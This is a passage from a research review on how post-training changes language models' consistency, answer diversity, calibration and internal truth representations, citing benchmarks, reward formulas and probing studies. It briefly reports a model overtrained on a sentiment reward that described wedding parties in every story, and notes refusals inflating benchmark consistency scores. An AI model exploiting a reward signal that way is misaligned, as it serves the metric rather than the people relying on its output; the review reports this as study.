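A model that changed sides on every second question with 67% confidence would match the Llama 3 base model's average score, and one that did so with 77% confidence would match its score on its worst topic. The base model's scores are therefore compatible with either a stable leaning on each topic or none. If the base model gives the possible answers nearly equal probabilities, that would also explain why its scores varied so little between topics, because even a complete change of sides would then have little effect on the score.

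Sharpness might also explain the exception. A small push that raises an answer's probability from 60% to 71% would raise a 98% probability only to 98.8%, so a sharp model moves less than a flat one as long as its top answer stays the same. Llama 3's top answer may usually have stayed the same when a question was paraphrased but not when the question itself changed. This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic, and Moore and colleagues leave the cause open. They could not examine the fine-tuning data because the developers had not published it.

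If a model's answers split evenly between "yes" and "no", the probabilities can show whether it was undecided every time or certain of opposite answers. The researchers deliberately chose a measure that counts only the second case as serious inconsistency. That is reasonable for judging how strongly a model contradicts itself, but it makes the score a poor guide to which version has the more settled views.

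The comparison with people has a related problem, because participants could only answer "yes" or "no", so someone who leaned 55–45 was recorded as certain. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this probably overstates human inconsistency. When they instead used the entropy of the top answers, which ignores confidence for both models and people, the gap between models and people narrowed. They do not discuss how using entropy affects the gap between base and chat models, and nobody appears to have published that reanalysis. It would be easy to do because the dataset and code are public.

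The prompts also differed. The base models needed a worked example ("Is this a question?", with the answer "yes") to answer in the right format, and the chat models generally did not receive one. In the *POSIX* experiments described earlier, a single example sharply reduced a base model's sensitivity to paraphrase, so some of the base models' advantage may come from the example.

### Related questions are not equivalent questions

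Even if the answers were scored perfectly, the questions on a topic might not all measure the same opinion. The five on euthanasia ask whether it is morally acceptable, whether it should be legal, whether individuals should have the right to decide when and how they die, whether legal euthanasia could be misused, and whether it could lead to a slippery slope. Someone may find euthanasia morally acceptable but oppose legalising it because they fear it would put pressure on the sick. Another person may support legalisation but still think misuse is possible, and so answer "yes" to all five. If the last two answers count as opposition, as the coding scheme implies, that person's score would be close to the maximum. The chat model's 0.4 could therefore reflect a considered but mixed view.

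The questions on women's rights, such as whether women should receive equal pay for equal work and whether the law should protect them from discrimination, are much easier to answer consistently. Moore and colleagues removed a question about whether women's rights are "adequately protected in your country", which a firm supporter could answer either way. Almost anyone who supports women's rights would probably score zero, and so would a model that has learned to give answers supporting them.

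The models tended to answer "yes", which could produce the same contrast. For the American topics in English, "yes" meant support in 94% of the uncontroversial questions but only 65% of the controversial ones. A model that always said "yes" would therefore look much more consistent about Thanksgiving than about gun control. Moore and colleagues report that Llama 3's chat version was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones. However, overall consistency hardly changed when they kept only the questions where "yes" meant support. Neither the coding nor the tendency to say "yes" is likely to explain most of the average inconsistency, although either could affect the results for a particular topic.

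### Models that stand in for a population

Whether divided answers are a fault depends on what the model is supposed to represent. If 60% of a population supports a policy, a model that imitates the population should say "yes" 60% of the time, so its samples should often disagree. The model is at fault only if the 60% changes when the question is reworded. A divergence score is the right measure for this purpose, and the flatness that makes it misleading about a single speaker's views is not a defect here. On the mixture-of-speakers view, a base model is already something like a population. In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), Moore says that "Often, we don't want perfect consistency", because on contested questions a model might do better to reflect a range of positions.

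Researchers began to compare models' opinions with public opinion in this way in 2023. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put questions from American opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, and the companies had tuned the other five on human feedback, through supervised or reinforcement learning. The researchers scored each model by how closely its distribution over the answer options matched that of the survey respondents. The tuned models generally matched the public less closely than the base models did. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since its models are several generations old. It also cannot isolate the effect of RLHF, because the tuned models were not all trained in the same way.

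*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) makes the comparison with current open models and follows it through the stages of post-training. Its targets are specified distributions, not poll results. The error is the total variation distance,

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|,

which is the share of probability that would have to move for the model to match the target. On average the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B were further from the targets than their base versions, by 0.15, 0.26 and 0.34. In OLMo 2, the error was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

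Post-training therefore made these models worse at giving divided answers, even when that was the task. The base models were not good at it either, and all of them failed on both targets with five options. A base model may express many different views, as a population does, but in the wrong proportions. Moore and colleagues likewise warn against using their results to justify replacing human survey participants with models.

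### Opposed framings of one issue

Inconsistency is a fault in an assistant that gives advice, even if nobody can say which answer is correct. Suppose one user asks why sweatshops harm workers, another asks why sweatshops help a poor country develop, and the assistant tells each that their premise is right. The advice then depends on who asked, and neither user learns anything about the balance of the evidence.

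Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-Bench*, built a test of this kind from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. It contains 114,745 pairs of prompts that begin "Explain why" and presuppose opposite sides of one issue. A language model compares the two replies and gives a mark, σ, from −2 for complete disagreement to 2 for complete agreement. The consistency score is

100 × (average σ + 2) ÷ 4.

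A model can score well without taking a side, because two neutral replies count as consistent. A pair of replies gets full marks if both are refusals and half marks if one is. In the first version of the study, from October 2025, Claude Haiku 3.5 scored highest, at 68.8. It refused one prompt in 30% of pairs and both in another 15%, which accounted for about 30 of its points. But Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68.3 with about 7 points from refusals, so a model can do well without refusing often. Some of Sonnet 4's consistency may still have come from caution, as almost a quarter of its replies cited a lack of information. In a January 2026 revision, Gupta and colleagues reported consistency ranging from about 10% to about 80%, with only Claude models at the high end.

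The first version included one base model, GLM-4.5-Air, which scored 7.4. Its post-trained version scored 34.4 without reasoning and 33.6 with it. Refusals explain almost none of this difference, since they contributed less than three points to either post-trained result. The base score is as low as the test can reliably measure, because the judge gave 8.1 to a set of the base model's reply pairs that were chosen for their contradictions, while human readers gave the same set 3.

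The mixture-of-speakers view predicts this, because a prompt such as "Explain why you believe that sweatshops are beneficial" implies a speaker who holds that belief. Moore and colleagues mostly asked direct questions with a choice of two answers, which give much less indication of who is speaking. A base model could therefore appear consistent in their study and change sides almost every time in VAL-Bench, even though its underlying tendencies are the same in both.

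Post-training made GLM more consistent, but its replies still contradicted each other more often than they agreed. Some post-trained models scored barely higher than the GLM base model. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, for example, scored 12.0. A model with a low score may still have a view, because the prompts ask it to argue a case, and arguing a case on request is legitimate. The test would reveal more about belief if it also recorded what each model said when asked for its own opinion.

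Models were more consistent on prominent issues than on obscure ones. This was also true of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which almost never refused. Gupta and colleagues suggest that developers' alignment data may concentrate on the prominent issues. If so, post-training has taught the models positions on particular subjects but has done little to unify their beliefs beyond those subjects. Pretraining alone also leaves models with some preferences. GLM's base model argued whichever side the prompt called for, but its replies appealed to accountability and equity more often than would be expected from the prompts.

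### Value ladders

A model can avoid most of these ambiguities if the two options differ in only one respect. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 outcomes and wrote a seven-step "ladder" for each, from less to more desirable. One ladder concerns ten minutes of human happiness, from a faint flicker of contentment at the bottom to the most intense happiness of a person's life at the top. The models then chose between each step and 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving an alligator from death. If a model prefers mild happiness to the alligator, it should also prefer strong happiness to the alligator. Let pₜ be the share of 20 trials in which it chose step t. A ladder passes against a given alternative if

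p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

The test responds to *Utility Engineering*, which reported in 2025 that models' preferences were highly coherent and became more so with scale. Ajayi and colleagues found less coherence, and it did not increase steadily with scale. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini 54.1%. Reasoning raised these figures to 58.6% and 74.3%.

In the results presented with *Incoherent Values?*, the base model of GLM-4.5 passed 10.1% of the time, and its post-trained version passed 70.7% or 79.5%, depending on the reasoning setting. The rule is strict, because one dip in six steps is enough to fail, but the difference is still large when estimated per step. If dips were independent, the base model would dip at about one step in three, and the post-trained version at about one in 18 or one in 27.

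This result is not quite the strong support that the researchers take it to be for the view that a base model is a superposition of personas from which post-training selects. If 40% of the personas prefer mild happiness to saving the alligator, and each of them is coherent, they will all prefer strong happiness too, so the share preferring happiness can only stay the same or rise. A fixed mixture of coherent personas would therefore pass every time. A model would fail only if the mixture changed from one step to the next, as the wording of the option brought different personas forward, or if the personas were incoherent.

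Sharpness also affects this test, but in the opposite direction from its effect on the divergence score. Near-ties reverse easily, so a model that is close to indifferent will often fail. A model that strongly prefers the alligator to any amount of happiness passes because it never chooses the ladder. A model that always picks the first option also passes, because the researchers reversed the order in half the trials and the model therefore chooses the ladder exactly half the time at every step. Ajayi and colleagues added measures of the overall trend partly because strict monotonicity does not distinguish between kinds of failure. Flatness could therefore have lowered the GLM base model's score in this study and improved the Llama 3 base model's score in Moore's.

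## How post-training narrows the range of answers

Post-trained models concentrate their probability on fewer answers than base models do, which has complicated most comparisons of the two so far. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, a model puts nearly all its probability on a few answers. The term comes from image generators that learn to produce only a few kinds of picture. The causes of this narrowing matter when deciding whether a model's consistency reflects belief unification or surface uniformity, because training that narrows a model's answers will often also make them agree, whatever the model is committed to.

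### Early reports of mode collapse

In 2022, people experimenting with OpenAI's models noticed that text-davinci-002's answers varied little. When they asked for a random number up to 100, the older base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied that there was no one answer. If the experimenter rewrote part of the reply and let the model continue, it often still ended by saying that individuals must decide for themselves whether to believe in bugs. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense. The change was therefore more than the uniform sharpening described earlier, which a higher temperature would reverse.

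The original report attributed the model's narrow answers to RLHF. It later emerged that OpenAI had probably fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples instead of using RLHF. A reply then reported that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, showed no such preference for 97, and added that davinci was probably the wrong base model for comparison. These findings came from only a handful of prompts, but they suggest that supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's answers without any reward, and that RLHF does not necessarily narrow them more.

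Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled test in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA-7B to summarise Reddit posts, using either SFT alone or SFT followed by RLHF, and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in both wording and meaning. Summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, so the model had drifted towards one style. But a comparison using a classifier that detects contradictions and entailments showed no meaningful difference between the two models. Models trained to follow general instructions showed no clear difference in diversity either, perhaps because the measures suit short texts. The experiment did not include the base model, so it measures only the diversity lost by adding RLHF after SFT, not the total loss from post-training.

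### Why rewards concentrate probability

Most reward training has two competing aims. It raises the average reward, and it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence as the measure of distance. In the notation of Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, the training maximises

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_base),

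where π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives reply y to a prompt, r(y) is the reward for that reply, and π_base is the model before reward training (often an SFT model, not a pure base model). A larger β means a weaker penalty.

This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_base(y) exp(β r(y)) ÷ Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = (1/β)[log π*(y) − log π_base(y) + log Z]. If this replaces r(y) in the first formula, the terms in π_base cancel and leave

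J(π) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on the trained model, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best possible model is therefore π*. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the same proof for whole reasoning traces.

In the solution, the odds of one reply against another are the old odds multiplied by exp(β × the difference in reward). Suppose a model gives one answer 40% of the time and another 60%, and the first earns 0.2 more reward. If β is 20, which corresponds to the penalty Kirk and colleagues used, the multiplier is exp(4), or about 55. The odds of the first answer rise from 2:3 to about 36:1, and its probability rises from 40% to about 97%.

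A reward gap of 0.2 can reflect a very weak preference. Standard reward models treat the chance that a rater prefers reply a to reply b as

1 ÷ (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))),

so a gap of 0.2 corresponds to a 55% preference. If 55 comparisons in every 100 favour one answer and 45 the other, the formula turns a near-even split among raters into near-unanimity in the model. The exact figures are only illustrative, because developers may rescale rewards before using them. Dierking and colleagues make the general point that a slight majority in the ratings can become a strong preference for the majority's view.

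Reward training also affects consistency differently from plain sharpening. In the invented Great Wall example, sharpening pushed the answers to the two wordings further apart. Suppose instead that denials of the myth earn 0.2 more reward in both wordings. With β at 20, the chance of a denial rises from 87.5% to 99.7% in the textbook wording and from 42.5% to 97.6% in the quiz wording. The chance that the two answers conflict falls from 56% to under 3%. A reward that favours the same answer in every wording can therefore make answers highly consistent across paraphrases.

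Training would do the same for a false answer. If raters preferred the myth by the same margin, the model would affirm it 89% of the time in the textbook wording and 99% in the quiz wording. Training concentrates probability on answers that earn reward, and these are true only to the extent that the people or programs giving the reward can recognise the truth. OpenAI once accidentally overtrained a GPT model on a reward for positive sentiment, and the model ended up describing a wedding party in every story it continued.

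The formula does not support either hypothesis about belief over the other. It gives the ideal probability of each reply to a prompt but does not specify what changes inside the network to produce it. It also does not determine how the model will answer prompts unlike those in training, where unification and uniformity make different predictions.

### Collapse as a property of the objective

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that under common settings the target has already collapsed, so even an algorithm that works perfectly will produce a collapsed model. On this account, the narrowing doesn't require a fault in the training procedure, such as too little exploration. The target collapses partly because of the exponential in the formula. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, a penalty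 weight as low as 0.001 leaves effectively a single solution. That weight makes β equal to 1,000, so a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

Equal rewards cause a different problem, and they are common when a program marks each answer as right or wrong. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem by a familiar method 90% of the time, by a rare but correct method 1% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Training removes the wrong answers, but because the two methods earn the same reward, the ratio between them stays at 90 to 1. The familiar method ends up with 99% of the probability, and weakening the penalty doesn't help the rare one. GX-Chen and colleagues propose giving good but rare answers extra reward. With β at 20, a bonus of about 0.225 would make the two methods equally likely. In their experiments with language models and a chemical model, this change increased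 diversity without lowering quality.

Even without the penalty, maximising average reward favours collapse, since any model that sometimes gives its second-best answer could raise its average by never giving it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this argument in full and concludes that the penalty only resists a pressure that comes from the reward term. It suggests dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes rare successes count for more. Outcomes should then appear in proportion to their rewards, so rewards of 0.9 and 0.7 would lead to shares of 56% and 44%. Ordinary ratings contain no such correction, and a rater who sees one joke at a time cannot penalise a model for telling everyone the same joke.

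These results describe the best possible solution, which actual training may never reach. When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the RLHF model's summaries of each post became even less varied, although the stronger penalty should have kept the model closer to the more varied SFT model. The formula therefore explains well the direction in which rewards push a model, but it is poor at predicting how much diversity a particular model will lose.

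### One-sided examples

Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward, but it still narrows the range of answers because its loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of the example answers. If every example takes the same side, the model with the lowest loss always takes that side.

Dierking and colleagues tested this on questions about cultural values, each with two reasonable answers, such as one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to choose one side. After a small fraction of one pass through the data, the models chose that side on nearly every new question, even when they had initially favored the other. The preference also appeared in questions about work and family, two subjects left out of the training, and in open-ended answers from models trained only on multiple-choice questions.

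This is some evidence for belief unification, since a habit of picking certain options would not carry over so well to new subjects and open-ended answers. However, the training was deliberately one-sided, whereas a developer's post-training combines many aims. The one-sided training also made the models worse at taking the opposite view on request.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

The study of 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints mentioned at the start shows in the most detail when the narrowing happens. Karouzos and colleagues gave each checkpoint prompts from 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and contested questions, and sampled 16 outputs per prompt. They mainly measured semantic diversity. Another network converted each output into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and semantic diversity was the average distance between these lists. The table gives the changes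 in percentage points, with the base model's diversity as 100%.

| Training line | Base to SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct end up with about the same diversity, but their diversity drops at different stages. Both lines go through the same kinds of training in the same order, so the type of training alone cannot explain this difference. The paper's abstract describes Think as losing more diversity overall, but these averages do not support that.

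The SFT data probably explains the difference between Think and Instruct. Think learned from the reasoning traces of two similar teacher models, which left little room for variety, while Instruct learned from a broader mix of sources. Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62 points. Further SFT on the broader data reduced that loss to 38 points, so it restored some of the diversity that the earlier SFT had removed.

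DPO then reduced diversity by 23 points in Instruct but only 4 in Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how much diversity each model had left before DPO. When a model's outputs are already alike, the preferred and rejected answers in a pair both resemble what it would write anyway, so training on them changes little. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not swap the datasets between the two model lines, and Instruct's preference pairs also differed from Think's. The study shows that diversity varies with the data, but it does not isolate which feature of the data matters.

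RL-Zero is harder to reconcile with the reward formula. Olmo's reinforcement learning has no KL penalty, which corresponds to an infinite β, so the ideal solution would contain only the highest-scoring replies. Yet the RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, probably because they stopped far short of that solution. They answered 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the diversity, but those rewarded for code that passed tests kept only 88%.

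Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's answers were less varied because it reasons before answering. They made the model skip its reasoning by supplying an empty reasoning block. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 points on harder geometry problems, but on almost every task the answers were no more varied than before. The narrowing is therefore in the trained network and doesn't depend on the reasoning format, though the experiment measured only the variety of final answers, not of the reasoning that led to them.

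Measures of word variety would have missed most of this narrowing. On a story-writing task, Think's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the model told similar stories in different words. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* earlier distinguished the variety of next-token predictions from that of whole outputs, and found that SFT and reward training affect the two differently. A model's token probabilities may therefore be a poor measure of how much its answers vary.

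### Removing wrong answers and narrowing right ones

Some loss of variety is an improvement, as when a model that gave five different answers to a sum learns to give only the correct one. But training can also make correct outputs less varied. To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both for all outputs and for correct outputs only. If training had only removed errors, the correct outputs would be as varied as before. The table gives the share of the overall loss of diversity that remained among correct outputs.

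| Task | Loss that remains among correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three datasets) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Function writing (HumanEval) | under 10% |

In programming, post-training therefore narrowed the range of answers mostly by removing wrong ones, while in instruction following it mostly reduced the number of distinct kinds of correct answer. Mathematics was in between, although the base model's correct answers varied little to begin with. On GSM8K, about half of the base model's 16 answers were correct, and those correct answers fell into 1.7 distinct kinds on average. The post-trained models averaged 1.3 to 1.6 kinds, and Think got about 15 of its 16 answers right.

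This loss of variety makes agreement between a model's answers less useful. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many answers and choose the most frequent one, which works if the errors differ from sample to sample. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4. Think had much less room to improve, but the pattern also appears between models of equal accuracy. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning on checkable answers often raises a model's chance of succeeding on one attempt but lowers its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts.

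Majority voting made every model worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. If a model gives the misconception more often than any other answer, the vote selects it even when some of the individual answers are right. The more concentrated the model's answers are, the less likely a sample is to reveal the error.

### Similar phrasing and opposite claims

The results on PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and contested subjects, are the most relevant to belief. Think's semantic diversity fell by 78% there, one of the largest losses in the study. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to judge whether one output in a pair followed from the other or contradicted it. For Think, contradictions still outweighed agreements, so its answers were phrased more alike but still made incompatible claims. For Instruct, agreements outweighed contradictions,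 so both its phrasing and its positions had become more uniform.

Think's result is what surface uniformity predicts, but its cause is unclear. The model may be expressing several legitimate positions on questions where people differ, or it may be incoherent, and Karouzos and colleagues say they cannot tell which. Rewording the questions would help distinguish the two, because each view in a stable range should keep roughly the same share of the answers. Classifier errors could also explain the result, because a program that compares short passages can mistake a difference of emphasis for a contradiction.

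Instruct's result does not prove that it has unified beliefs either. The test repeated the same prompts instead of asking about each issue in several ways, so a model could answer each prompt consistently and still change its position when the question changed. The two lines do show that similar losses of semantic diversity can occur with quite different amounts of contradiction, so semantic diversity is a poor substitute for a consistency test.

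### Larger models and more training examples

Larger models, which know about more subjects, give more varied answers than smaller ones before post-training but not after it, as Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They asked Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion to write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model then labelled eight features of each story, such as its location, genre and main character's name, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels.

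Diversity rose with size in the base models and mostly fell with size in the instruction-tuned versions, so the gap was widest for the largest models. Asking the tuned models to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories at once, recovered some of the diversity but did not close the gap. The one exception to the downward trend was Llama, whose diversity stayed about the same across sizes when it wrote several stories at once.

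Springer and colleagues explain the trend with a formula that resembles the mixture of speakers described earlier. If x is the prompt, y the response and z its content, such as the topic and plot, then

P(y | x) = ∫ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z) dz.

Here R is the distribution of possible contents, and Q describes how the model puts a given content into words. Developers mainly want post-training to improve Q, but the example answers cover a narrow range of contents, and SFT narrows R to match. Larger models fit the examples more closely, so they lose more variety. In the researchers' own training runs, models that fitted the post-training data better wrote less varied stories, and adding more examples reduced variety further.

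The comparison of released models is weaker evidence for this explanation than those runs, because the developers of Qwen and Llama also trained them on preferences. The prompts also differed, since the base models received the opening words of a story to continue and the tuned models received a request. Some of the base models' variety came from stories that were poor or off the subject. The researchers prevented much of the loss of variety by having models write a short description of the content before the text and excluding that description from the post-training loss. On the story test, this method closed about 85% of the gap between a model with 2.5 billion parameters and its base model.

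The missing answers also seem to be recoverable. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) asked the post-trained Qwen3-4B ten times to invent a monster for an underground world. It described a translucent child spirit every time, under names such as "Hollow Echo" and "Hollow Glimmer". To restore variety, they took varied answers from the base models, had the post-trained models rewrite them in their own style, and used DPO to favour the more unusual of two answers of similar quality. The table gives the average number of distinct answers per prompt on NoveltyBench, a test of variety in repeated answers.

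| Model | Base | Post-trained | After ordinary DPO | After DPO for variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 7.4 |

DPO raised variety when the pairs rewarded difference, but lowered it or left it unchanged when they rewarded quality alone. When the researchers chose OLMo's pairs at random from the same filtered answers, its variety score was 5.8, about the same as before the extra training. As in the Olmo study, the effect on variety depended on the examples as well as the method. Most other test scores did not fall much, although Llama's score for following exact instructions fell from 74% to 68%.

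Stories and monsters have no correct version, so a model can lose variety in them without any change in what it treats as true. These experiments are therefore evidence about how post-training narrows outputs, not about whether it makes a model's beliefs more stable. They do suggest caution about larger models, whose greater consistency may partly come from fitting the post-training examples more closely.

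### The effect of the chat template

Part of the narrowing depends on the prompt's format. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, tested five instruction-tuned models on nine tasks, giving each instruction both in the model's full chat template and on its own. The bare instruction produced more varied output in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When asked for random news, for example, a model given the bare instruction wrote headlines on sport, health, politics and other subjects, but with the template it wrote overwhelmingly about science. Raising the temperature did not remove the difference.

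The researchers then changed parts of the template. Replacing its special markers with meaningless ones restored a little variety, while plain labels such as "user" and "assistant" still reduced it. Only giving the instruction without any template restored most of the variety. With the template, entropy was already lower in the first few tokens, so the model settled early on one kind of answer. This fits the persona selection account, on which signs of a chat make the model more likely to take on the Assistant character and less likely to take on others. Yun and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, that models learn to associate these formats with the answers that followed them in training.

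If a model's answers are uniform mainly inside a chat template, that uniformity may not extend to other contexts, which counts against unification. But an instruction without a template can leave it unclear what kind of text the model should write, and variety from that source is little evidence about the model's beliefs. The study included no base models in its main comparison, so it cannot show how much of the narrowing would remain without the template. It also did not test whether the templates changed the answers to factual questions. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained one model with several formats and found that matching the format in training and use mattered for mathematics and for following instructions but made little difference to knowledge questions.

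### Confidence before and after post-training

Narrower answers make a model look more certain, whether or not it is more often right. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives an 80% probability are correct. Pretraining encourages calibration because the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. The standard example of post-training weakening calibration is OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on exam questions, but the match was much worse after post-training. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes this as a general risk, since pretrained models are often well calibrated and RLHF can spoil this by skewing the distribution towards the likelier answers.

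This follows from the reward formula. Suppose a model is given many questions on which answer A is right 80% of the time and answer B 20%, and it cannot distinguish the two cases. A calibrated model that samples its answers gives A 80% of the time and is right 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, A earns 0.6 more than B on average. With β at 20, training multiplies the odds of A over B by more than 160,000, so the model answers A almost every time. Its accuracy rises to 80%, but it now assigns A a probability of almost 100%. Reward training has made the model more accurate and more consistent but worse calibrated, and the model still cannot distinguish the two cases.

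Giving a narrower range of answers can be the right behaviour for an assistant. If a claim is 80% likely to be true, a user would rather hear "probably" every time than "yes" four times out of five and "no" otherwise. The uncertainty is then expressed in the words of the answer, and the probability of those words no longer measures it. Consistency scores that treat a post-trained model's token probabilities as degrees of belief may therefore measure how reliably the model gives a particular reply. A base model's probabilities would come closer to measuring how likely the answer is to be true.

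More recent results show that the added confidence is often not matched by accuracy. The tuned Dolly models described earlier were much more confident than their base versions, but their answers were still guesses. OLMo 2 moved further from its target distributions at each stage of post-training. Neither result is a full before-and-after test of calibration on current models. Such a test would need to compare accuracy with both token probabilities and the confidence a model expresses in words.

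Training can also reward a model for giving answers at the right frequencies. *MaD-RL* (2026) samples a group of answers, counts how often each occurs, and rewards the model for bringing each answer's share closer to a known target. One such reward is the logarithm of an answer's target share divided by its actual share. If a model should call heads and tails equally often but calls heads 80% of the time, "heads" gets a reward of log(0.5 ÷ 0.8), or −0.47, and "tails" gets log(0.5 ÷ 0.2), or +0.92. The reward for an answer falls as the answer becomes too common. An ordinary rating of a single reply cannot do this. The method requires known target shares, which nobody has for most questions of fact or value.

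## What changes inside the network

Researchers often cannot tell from answers alone whether post-training has unified a model's beliefs, so they have also compared the activations (the numbers each layer computes while processing text) of base and post-trained models. For short factual statements, the internal signal that separates true from false is nearly the same before and after post-training. It is much less clear that either version has a single signal for every kind of truth.

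### Finding a truth direction

The simplest way to find a truth direction is to give a model many statements labelled true or false, record the activations at the last token in one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

t = (mean activation on true statements) − (mean activation on false statements).

The activation, h, is a list of several thousand numbers, and so is t. The probe multiplies the two lists item by item, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

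p(true) = σ(h · t), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a network had only two numbers per activation, with an average of (1, 2) for true statements and (−1, −1) for false ones. The truth direction would be (2, 3). A new statement with the activation (0.5, 1) scores 4, so the probe gives it a 98% chance of being true. One with the activation (−1, 0) scores −2 and gets 12%.

Post-training changes the base model's weights but not its architecture, so researchers can compute t in the base model and apply it to the post-trained model's activations. If post-training had rearranged how the network represents truth, the base model's probe would fail on the post-trained model, even if a new probe trained on the post-trained model worked well.

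Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They compared each base model with its instruct version and a version that had only supervised fine-tuning. The test statements were short and unambiguous, such as "The city of Kozhikode is in India."

### Where the network stores facts

Du and colleagues first asked whether post-training moves the facts themselves. They used activation patching, which copies part of the network's state from one run into another. The model first processes a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the researchers save its activations. It then processes a false statement that differs only in the subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". The researchers repeat the false run, each time replacing the activation at one token and one layer with the saved one, and measure

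log [P("TRUE") ÷ P("FALSE")].

A high value means the replaced activation carried information that makes the model label the statement true. Repeating the replacement for every token and layer produces a map of where that information is. In both versions of each model, the important positions were the subject, the object and the last token.

For Llama, the maps of the base and post-trained versions correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets, including one taken from the post-training data. Mistral's base and instruct versions matched equally well. The one exception was Mistral's SFT version on negated Spanish translations, where the correlation was −0.08. That test used only 15 pairs of statements, and the model gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% even for the false ones, which left little difference for patching to detect.

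The maps are coarse because the researchers set every effect in the lower half of the range to zero and rounded the rest to ten steps. A high correlation therefore means the strongest locations match, but individual locations still differed by up to half the scale.

Activations copied from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but activations copied in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and adds new ones that the base model cannot use. This is compatible with the earlier finding by Fierro and colleagues that instruction-tuned LLaMA models recalled more about a subject than their base model did.

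### The same truth direction in both versions

Du and colleagues trained probes on five topics and tested them on a sixth. The table gives each probe's accuracy. "Own probe" means one trained on the same version of the model it was tested on.

| Test topic | Llama base, own probe | Llama Instruct, own probe | Llama Instruct, base probe | Mistral Instruct, own probe | Mistral Instruct, base probe |
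|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.8% |
| Spanish translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% | 84.1% | 88.8% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% | 87.9% | 90.2% |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
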